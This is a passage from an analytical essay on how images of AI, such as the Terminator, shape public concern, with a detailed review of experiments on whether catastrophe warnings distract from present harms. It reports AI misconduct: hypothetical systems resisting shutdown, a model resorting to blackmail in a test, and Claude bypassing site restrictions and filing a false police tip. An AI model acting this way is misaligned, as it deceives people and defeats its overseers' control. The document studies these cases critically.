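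In this example, though, the only inevitable outcome is that neither country will slow down alone. An agreement that both could verify would change the outcome, which is why the executives asked for a *coordinated* slowdown. Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens the case for haste, because a country far ahead can slow down a little and stay in front. If the benefits of speed are so great that it is better for both countries to race than for both to slow down, there is no dilemma, but then the case for haste depends on those benefits rather than on competition with China.

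A race to develop AI doesn't determine who owns it. China and the United States are both competing, but Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese AI policy as centrally planned and American policy as reliant on private companies.

The critics' preferred options can also conflict. Six companies are easier to monitor, or to bring into an agreement, than sixty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that spreading powerful AI more widely raises doubts about whether anyone can monitor it, so neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe. An agreement among rival companies to slow down might itself break competition law. Anyone who wants both a slower pace and smaller companies has to explain how to slow development while keeping companies small.

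### Benefits and fatalism

Defenders of haste also point to what AI could do for people. Barkett recounts Amodei's projection that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person within a decade. If there is even a modest chance of that, delay would harm people, most of them poor. This is a better argument than inevitability because it treats building AI as a choice and gives a reason for it, which others can weigh against the dangers. Barkett objects that such essays present the poor as beneficiaries but give them no part in producing the vision. That is a fair complaint about who decides, though the benefits may still be real. Even real benefits would not show that the present owners should stay in charge.

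Critics of the progress imaginary can be fatalistic too. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that some critical scholarship makes AI's harms seem so deeply embedded that regulation looks futile. They add that the same camp favours regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act, so its fatalism has limits. Similarly, in *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues insist that the industry's future is not inevitable, but they also call AI "an inherently centralizing technology" and say that its solutions always make life worse for the most marginalised people. If centralisation were inherent in AI, competition law could do little about it, and public ownership would only move the power to the state.

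### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

If AI spreads everywhere, the people who called this inevitable will seem to have been right, even if their forecast helped to bring it about. The outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was self-fulfilling. That depends on whether AI would have spread even if few people had believed it was inevitable. If AI had a 95% chance of transforming an industry when managers thought this inevitable and a 90% chance when they didn't, the belief would hardly matter. If the second figure were 30%, the belief would account for most of the 95% chance.

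Bareis and Katzenbach describe how an option can become a promise and then a requirement. Once governments have announced a future and funded it, their reputations depend on delivering it, and laboratories and companies come to rely on the money. Bareis and Katzenbach add that such plans still meet resistance and sometimes fail.

One way to distinguish a true forecast from a self-fulfilling one is to look at the reasons behind it. *Why do we need social singularity?* accepts that technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, is useful for identifying hard limits such as energy, but argues that it underrates institutions and interests. A forecast of huge investment depends on people's confidence in a way that a forecast based on the physical limits of chips does not. Evidence that customers were asking for AI before the data centres went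 up would support a true forecast, while evidence that companies built first, citing the forecast, and then pressed customers to use the capacity would support a self-fulfilling one. Researchers could also compare similar industries or countries where belief in inevitability differed, to see whether AI spread just as fast where people doubted it.

China justified its 2017 AI plan partly by noting that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy, and American leaders now cite China. Each government is right that the other is racing, but they create the race between them and could end it only by acting together. It is therefore useful to ask whether each would slow down if the other verifiably did. Trump has refused to "stifle growth" on the grounds that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution, a reason that would still apply if China stopped.

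## The case that familiar images misrepresent loss of control

President Trump's joke about attacking robots did not answer the industry leaders who wanted a slower pace, because loss of control need not involve robots. Many people who worry about advanced AI have complained about this kind of reply for years. They think the Terminator has given the public a wrong idea of the danger and an easy reason to laugh at it, whereas Ball thinks it draws too much attention to catastrophe.

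The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021, after the host played a clip from *Terminator 2*, that AI risk didn't look much like the film. She thought stories in which robots come to hate humanity and shoot everyone had damaged work on the problem, because anyone who had them in mind would find the worry ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneous malice in machines a "cartoon fear". His guest Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, said that all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, collected these remarks to argue against them.

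### Malice, consciousness and robot bodies

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual argument about superintelligent AI to two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with nearly any final goal.

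If a company told such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, the system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. It would also have a reason to take over factories and power stations, and even to turn human bodies into paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this example in 2003. In a similar example, which a textbook credits to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI takes the Earth's resources to build computers for a mathematical proof.

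Neither story involves hatred, and the systems don't have to be conscious, just as a chess program can defend its king without feeling anything about it. People who think the danger is hatred may find a courteous assistant reassuring, but a system can be courteous whatever goal it is pursuing. Images of armed robots also mislead people about which machines to watch. The paperclip system does its damage through computers, markets and power grids that people have already connected to it.

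### What Skynet wanted

skluug thinks that when somebody asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, the honest answer is yes. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Those two statements explain both why the film's plot works and why researchers are worried.

The objection that Skynet acts out of hatred is also mistaken. In the first *Terminator*, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. HAL, in *2001*, turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, which it believes would endanger the mission. All three are examples of instrumental convergence, more or less as Bostrom describes it. skluug suspects that people are confusing *The Terminator* with *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how loathsome humans are.

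Attempts to avoid the Terminator image can also distort the risk. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", based on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one of them, AI systems seek influence. Matthews took that to mean persuading people, but Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. Christiano didn't know whether the article's theme had led to the misreading or the misreading had led to the theme.

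skluug is right about the scripts, but an imaginary is what people carry around afterwards. Piper and Harris knew the subject well, and both associated the film with a hatred that isn't in it. If they did, less attentive viewers probably do as well, and so the picture in people's heads can be misleading even though the screenplay is fairly accurate. skluug also concedes that the films hardly portray superintelligence, since the humans get a roughly fair fight. On that point the real danger would be worse than the film.

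skluug thinks disowning the film doesn't prevent ridicule, since people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and the speaker is still warning of that. On this view, someone who says "it's not like the Terminator" and then describes machines killing everyone will sound confused or evasive. This is plausible, but neither Piper nor skluug offers evidence of how audiences react. Trump's joke shows that opponents find the robots useful, but not that his listeners would have taken the warning seriously without them.

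A familiar film might even help. The philosopher Toby Ord credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with part of the political support for tracking asteroids. But a comet had recently struck Jupiter and made the news, so it is hard to say how much the films contributed. Ord was also not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

### Stories that say more about people

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the science writer Amanda Gefter rejects both the Hollywood story and the corrected one. She thinks tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Like Calo, she also thinks they serve companies as marketing. She cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said on television that GPT-4 had hired a human through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out, and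 had lied about being a robot. Gefter checked the transcripts and calls his version wildly misleading, partly because human researchers had guided the model.

Gefter's main argument comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. A living cell must keep rebuilding itself or die, so things can be good or bad for it. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist, so it has no stake in anything. Hinton has argued that self-preservation would emerge as a means to some other goal. Di Paolo argues that it has to be the core goal, which would require something organised like a living body. Gefter adds that an AI that really cared about itself would be much less useful to its owner, because it would sometimes decline to work.

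Di Paolo may be right about caring, but the paperclip argument is about what a system does. A system can block its own shutdown without caring whether it survives. Melanie Mitchell, whom Gefter also interviewed, came close to agreeing when she said that systems let loose with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

The role a model plays may come from stories about AI. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail. The company now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reports that Elon Musk accepted some of the blame for such text. If Anthropic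 is right, Gefter is right that the model was repeating people's own stories to them. But then images of AI as a menace also affect how AI behaves, whatever their effect on the public.

### A false tip to the police

A minor example of what Mitchell feared from systems loose in the real world soon appeared. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them on US government agencies' sites. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, for instance, and bypassed restrictions on access to data.

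In the case that made headlines, a Claude model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out as an exercise. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

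Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This resembles the paperclip argument on a trivial scale, since the system treats a limit as an obstacle to the job. A more mundane explanation, that the model misjudged where an exercise ended, fits the false tip just as well. People also remained in charge. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. However, it is describing its own product and withheld details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check these claims.

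Journalists evidently don't need a hostile machine to recognise a small failure of control. Fortune ran an Associated Press story that connected the tip, sent through a web form, to other unintended actions by AI models and to calls for regulation. A person who expected loss of control to look like Skynet might not have counted the tip as an example, and might have classed it as an everyday harm, which it also is. However, an OpenAI model's escape from a test environment had already made such incidents news, and the unsolved murder added to the story's appeal.

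### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh argues that AI harms too small to do lasting damage alone could do so together. Her paper distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. In the decisive kind, superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe through one abrupt, large-scale event. In the accumulative kind, less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

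Her illustration is set in 2040, when nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and criminals can exploit household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response, so regional conflicts grow into wars. The same blackout would do far less harm to a society whose citizens had savings and believed what their governments told them.

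The two kinds of risk call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons to guard against a single superintelligent system. For accumulating harms, she wants many regulators that each watch one sector and share warning signs, as financial regulators do.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how fast Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy did recover from Covid-19.

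If Kasirzadeh is right, it is a mistake to separate present harms from existential risk, as people usually do. Hinton, for example, once said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI's present harms. But in the 2040 scenario, surveillance, misinformation and lost work make up the catastrophe, so noticing them means noticing an existential risk. Kasirzadeh applies this only to social harms that could weaken whole systems.

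She calls the scenario a "perfect storm", a phrase that a disaster film made popular, and its ending would suit such a film. The slow decline before the blackout would be harder to film.

### Losing influence while the economy grows

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that might not include a blackout. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because none of these systems has ever been able to run without human work. A government that relies on taxes needs its citizens to be productive, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

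AI could let companies and governments everywhere stop relying on people. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose business to companies that don't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. Governments could live on taxes on AI profits. They might share the money out, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer have any influence over what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems make more profitable use of the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

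In this account, people as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, so catching a rogue model would not help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single defining event. It places much of the remedy outside the laboratory, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

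Humans could lose influence over their culture even if AI is friendly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over as adviser, therapist and partner because it can offer limitless patience and affection, which most people can't get from other people. Critics of companion apps fear that companies will exploit their users' trust, but human influence would shrink even if the companies were honest and the users better off.

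The progress imaginary might hide this loss of control best. Growth would be fast, crime low and public services efficient, so a minister who judged by those measures would see success. Asking which companies were gaining power would not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, with no human holding it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for imagining societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, whereas in the past people have changed the course of technologies by organising against them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, and that police equipped with AI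 could break up protests before they grew. These are reasons to think that resistance might fail, but it would still be very odd if hardly anyone resisted.

People can resist only what they notice. To help them notice gradual loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements rather than a better story. These include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of widely consumed culture that humans still create. Published every quarter, such figures could draw attention to gradual loss of control as the unemployment rate does to lost work.

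## The case that images follow events and interests

Sceptics about the power of AI images think people mostly worry about risks they experience or see in the news, while companies and politicians promote the concerns that suit them. The unemployment rate, for example, draws attention because people know what it is like to lose a job, which they didn't need to learn from films. On this view, images such as the Terminator illustrate concerns people already have. If the sceptics are right, the public would rank AI's dangers much as it does now even if newspapers stopped printing pictures of killer robots.

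### Monster carrots

Scientists and officials blamed fiction for public fears long before ChatGPT. To find out how people use fiction, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) recorded 20 British focus groups for *Science fiction fears?*, with 133 participants discussing genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). The participants named more than 40 books and films, mostly as shorthand, such as "Frankenstein" for an arrogant or careless scientist. One woman used "Frankenfoods" to make fun of fears about GM food, because the word made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. When participants argued that a fictional danger might come true, they cited real events as support, such as the thalidomide disaster, the nuclear bomb and the invasion of Iraq.

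Press references to fiction also failed to predict which technology worried the groups most. Over six months, such references appeared in 26% of British press articles about nanotechnology but 9% of those about GM crops. Yet GM crops caused the most disquiet in the groups and nanotechnology the least. People objected to GM crops because of Monsanto, the food on their plates and the lack of consultation. When someone mentioned *The Day of the Triffids*, a novel about killer plants, another participant said the scary part was more likely a crop that drove a multinational's profits. This counts against the view that monsters stop people from noticing corporate power.

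Three technologies are too few to establish a pattern. Hughes and Kitzinger also warn that people may play down fiction's influence to avoid looking gullible, noting that those who claim to believe nothing in the papers go on to rely on news reports when they argue. One of the 20 groups had never heard of stem cell research and took its idea of human cloning entirely from films. Its members thought a clone would be the same age as the original and blink at the same moment. Fiction seems to matter most when people have no other source of information, which fits Drezner's view of why it shapes ideas about AI catastrophe.

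The groups were also less sceptical about hopeful fiction. They laughed at swarms of tiny robots but pointed out that the phones in *Star Trek* had become real. Many believed that stem cell research had already produced face and limb transplants. Hughes and Kitzinger attribute this belief partly to a decade of promises by the research's supporters. If they are right, the progress imaginary may influence people more than the menace imaginary, because fewer people treat it as fiction.

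Sceptics can draw support from the sociologist William Gamson. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) compared media commentary on four issues, including nuclear power, with working people's conversations about them. He concluded that people "aren't so dumb" and that they combine what the media offer with other resources. But he also concedes that when the media systematically omit something, certain ways of framing an issue become extremely unlikely. Irony therefore helps an audience only so much, because someone can find the Terminator ridiculous and still never have heard that people might lose influence over a government that no longer needs their taxes.

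### Complements, not substitutes

The distraction hypothesis assumes that worrying more about one AI risk means worrying less about others. Sceptics think worry about one risk tends to increase worry about the others, because someone who learns a new reason to distrust AI is unlikely to find the old reasons less convincing.

Surveys show that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others, which could mean that one worry raises another or that some people worry more about everything. In a survey for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated how much various possible results of AI development worried them, including threats to their jobs and AI-generated scam calls. Their answers were correlated enough to form a single scale, with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American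 adults into four groups by their views on AI's risks. The groups more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious, and AI is unlikely to have caused that concern. To learn whether one worry raises another, researchers have to change one of them experimentally, as Hoes and Gilardi did when they found that catastrophe headlines did not reduce concern about present harms.

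Their result led the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known supporters of the distraction argument, to make a public admission. In 2023 he and Sayash Kapoor had responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter on AI Snake Oil. Their post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, said that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. Techdirt reported that Narayanan also tweeted that people had repeatedly "strategically deployed" long-term concerns to draw attention away from present harms. He then co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which added that a focus on rogue AI might make likelier dangers worse by giving industry leaders more power.

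In 2025 Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished a version about individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from one about the advocacy coalitions that influence public policy. In the second version, one camp's success could hurt the other even if no voter's opinion changed. He thought events had not supported this version either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he said, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

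Narayanan's change of mind is some evidence, because he follows AI policy closely and had publicly defended his earlier position. But his view on coalitions is one expert's interpretation of recent history, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't confirm it.

Narayanan still disagreed with the other side's forecasts. On Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 70% and thought artificial general intelligence was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave it at most a 1% chance of arriving by about 2030, an estimate that looks much harder to defend now. Yet both wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose what their systems can do. Kokotajlo wanted the public to be warned of what was coming, and Narayanan thought disclosure would help with the dangers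 that concerned him.

Whether two worries reinforce each other politically therefore depends on the remedy. Disclosure helps with both, but keeping models secret may not. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that alarm about powerful AI would lead companies to restrict access to their models, making it harder for outside researchers to deal with existing security flaws.

### Events and personal experience

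An image that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change in concern. The Terminator was as famous in 2025 as in 2026. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in a year, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026). A sceptic would attribute the rise to new products and layoffs.

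The newspaper offers another explanation, that AI executives keep warning of mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, for example, predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. If such warnings changed people's minds, people were responding to a vision of the future that a powerful company promoted, which is close to what scholars call an imaginary. The poll can't separate the two explanations. But only 30% of respondents feared for their own jobs, so many were worried about something they did not expect to happen to them.

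Direct experience of AI seems to matter too. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 75% of surveyed public-sector workers who used AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. Using AI may have reassured them, or the optimists may have been the first to try it. But more than 70% of each group worried about security and privacy, so using AI did not remove every concern.

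One of Hughes and Kitzinger's groups, made up of Muslim women, suggests that images and experience can work together. It was the only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology. The women mentioned science fiction in which machines identify people on sight, and immediately connected it to the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their fear may have depended on both the fiction, which gave them a device to imagine, and their experience, which gave them a reason to fear it.

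### When the interest comes first

Suppose a researcher finds that countries whose leaders talk constantly about an AI race also spend the most on AI. The talk may have led to the spending. But a government that had already decided to subsidise its technology companies would also want a good reason to give voters, and a race with China is one. In that case, the policy led to the image.

Companies can choose images in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan note that OpenAI cited malicious propaganda as one reason for publishing so little about GPT-4. A company that wants to keep its methods from competitors has a motive to talk about propaganda, whether or not that danger influenced its decision. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and wrote of coming abundance in 2024. He seems to have chosen each picture to suit the occasion, though a person can sincerely believe that AI is both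 dangerous and valuable. Interests explain much less about most of the other signatories, since they were academics outside the industry, a fact that volunteers for the statement pointed out in TIME.

The argument from interests is in tension with the argument that audiences see through fiction. Companies pay to promote an image because they expect it to influence somebody. If they are right, images affect what people notice, and interests only explain who chose the images. A sceptic can avoid this problem by claiming that images only help powerful people justify decisions they have already made. This bolder claim implies that the same decisions would go ahead if the image became unavailable or embarrassing.

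People who argue about AI rarely cite images or interests as their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, and compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises on which they disagreed. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks that a failure might leave no second chance.

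Disagreements about jobs were also mostly about forecasts and causes. Disagreements about companionship seemed to depend more on values and definitions, though the sample was too small to be sure. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but he questioned whether their company was as good as human company.

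This helps the sceptics, since evidence can narrow disputes about causes and forecasts. But Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave, and make no claim about their motives. In 76% of cases the argument relied on at least one unstated premise, which the software had to infer. An image could easily supply such a premise. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute over existential risk as whether AI is an artefact its makers can control or a process that develops in ways they can't foresee, which is close to the difference between picturing a tool and picturing a creature.

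### The institutional reply

Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that produced the concept of imaginaries, can answer sceptics that an imaginary works through institutions, budgets and habits, so it can have large effects even if no survey detects a change in anyone's opinion. Scientists for Global Responsibility observe that cultural meanings influence science, industry, investment and regulation as well as the public, who are often criticised for responding to such meanings instead of real risks.

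A government might set up an agency in a year when everyone is talking about runaway AI. The agency hires people who can test models for sabotage, buys them computers and publishes a count of escapes. Ten years later, its staff may find the Terminator silly and may even worry about discrimination when they are at home, but the agency still has nobody whose job is to hear from tenants whom a screening program turned away. In *Making things political*, Eliasoph and Lichterman similarly found that people can express and even think thoughts in one situation that they can't easily express or think in another. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares AI critics to American reformers who could not challenge punishment itself, so they could only ask whether officials administered it fairly. Talk of "safe AI" might likewise limit activists to auditing systems they would rather oppose.

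This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an opinion survey can settle the matter. But critics who accept that public opinion may not have changed can no longer say that the image misleads the public. Chubb and colleagues concluded that it does, and much of the case against the Terminator assumes the same.

The reply can also make the claim impossible to refute. If voters worry less about discrimination, a defender can say the image hid it from them. If they worry just as much, the defender can say the image works through institutions instead. And if an institution does act on discrimination, the defender can say a rival imaginary has taken hold there. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian literature review, concludes that the effect of science fiction is complex and depends strongly on context. That is probably true, but no one can test a theory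 that doesn't specify the contexts.

People who make the institutional claim should therefore name, in advance, an institution, a danger that its guiding image leaves out, and a period of time. They could compare the imagined agency with one that has similar powers, funding and lobbyists but was founded after a scandal over biased software. If both agencies gave everyday harms about the same share of staff and investigations five years later, the founding image would not have mattered much. The order of events matters too, because talk of runaway AI can't have determined the agency's budget and duties if they were settled before that talk became common.

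Minutes and draft bills would be better evidence still, because they can show whether officials never thought of an option or considered it and dropped it. Dropped options, such as SB 243's rule on habit-forming rewards, should count against the institutional claim unless its supporters can show that the image made the danger seem less serious.

Sceptics should also accept a test of their view. Researchers could collect AI incidents that did similar damage to similar numbers of people, then ask readers who know nothing about the coverage to rate how closely each incident resembles a film about rogue machines. If the film-like incidents consistently received more news stories and hearings than the others, even where no company or politician gained from the publicity, events and interests would not be enough to explain what people notice.

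## Do catastrophe warnings reduce concern about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether people who have just read headlines about AI catastrophe become less concerned about the harm AI already does. Their experiments led Arvind Narayanan to publicly disown the distraction argument. They ran three online studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

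In each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a danger to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

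Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause a given problem or be capable of causing it, a measure they call capability. They later suspected that this question conflated two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in Study 3.

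People in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophes than immediate harms, and that the catastrophes were less likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. This would be strange if the impact scale measured the amount of damage, since existential catastrophes include the end of humanity. Some respondents may have used the scale to express how seriously they took the subject.

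### What the headlines changed

The catastrophe headlines did make people take catastrophe more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. These numbers are regression coefficients, which here are roughly the difference in average rating between the group that read the headlines and the control group. If one reader in four moved up by a point and nobody else moved, the coefficient would be 0.25.

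Each coefficient has a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to produce p-values below 0.05 by chance. They therefore also reported adjusted p-values, which are higher to account for the number of tests.

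The distraction hypothesis concerns the ratings of immediate risks. The catastrophe headlines had these effects on them:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
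| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one in Study 1 remains significant after the adjustment. Kasperson and colleagues' theory of social amplification predicts increases, because fear of one AI danger should spread to others. These results support the theory only weakly. Several of the numbers come from the same people, so six increases out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, and the clearest increase shrank when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement.

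The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, but the 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and just missing it is a poor reason to dismiss a result. The fall is also consistent with the concern raised in the *BMJ* article. If news of a robot apocalypse makes biased software seem trivial, people should rate the impact of such software lower, even if they think the harm is no less likely. Participants in Study 2 rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely but less serious.

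Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. It was larger and asked the same question about impact, and the rating rose slightly. The p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but hard to reconcile with one of 0.42. The study's other two ten-point measures put a similar limit on any fall. If a few catastrophe headlines do make Americans less concerned about present harms, the reduction is probably less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

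Half the people in Study 2 were British, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference. If the headlines had no effect on the Americans, the fall among the British would have to be about 0.84 points, larger than any other effect in the table. There is no obvious reason why British readers would be so much more easily distracted.

The article's title is slightly stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no *consistent* evidence of distraction. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

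### Ratings that never run out

When people rate each risk on a separate scale, they can give catastrophe a higher score without lowering their scores for job losses or discrimination. Such ratings can therefore detect whether people belittle present harms, but not whether the risks compete. Studies of the Covid-19 pandemic found better evidence that risks compete for attention than that they compete for worry, and Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are much closer to measuring worry. Their result is what we would expect if attention is limited but worry isn't.

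Ranking the risks would force people to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings by impact in their first two studies, and also by likelihood in the second, but dropped rankings from the third. All the figures they give in the article to test the distraction hypothesis come from the separate scales.

The exposure was also short. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, whereas critics of catastrophe talk are concerned about years of it. Repetition might build up an effect too small to detect after one reading, or it might do nothing, since the effects of a single message tend to fade. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either nothing or one of several statements about AI and automation by a fictional politician. A statement predicting fewer jobs and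 worse working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. An American election and the fall of the German government in the meantime may have helped erase the effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants read text about existential risk, which need not involve a hostile machine like the Terminator, so the experiments bear on the distraction hypothesis but only indirectly on the menace imaginary. The control group had presumably grown up with the same films about hostile machines as the other participants. If those films had long ago made the whole population less alert to discrimination, comparing the groups wouldn't show it. But the control group's high concern about immediate harms does count against the strong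 claim that the menace imaginary keeps people from noticing those harms.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but people who answer surveys online may know more than most about what AI does now, so they may be harder to distract from present harms. The control group read nothing, so some of the measured effects may come from reading about AI in general.

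Freire and colleagues, reviewing the risks of human-like AI, say the finding is evidence against the simple hypothesis that catastrophe warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That seems about right, because even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, an agency with 40 inspectors that assigns more of them to one has fewer for the other.

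### Warnings that people find persuasive

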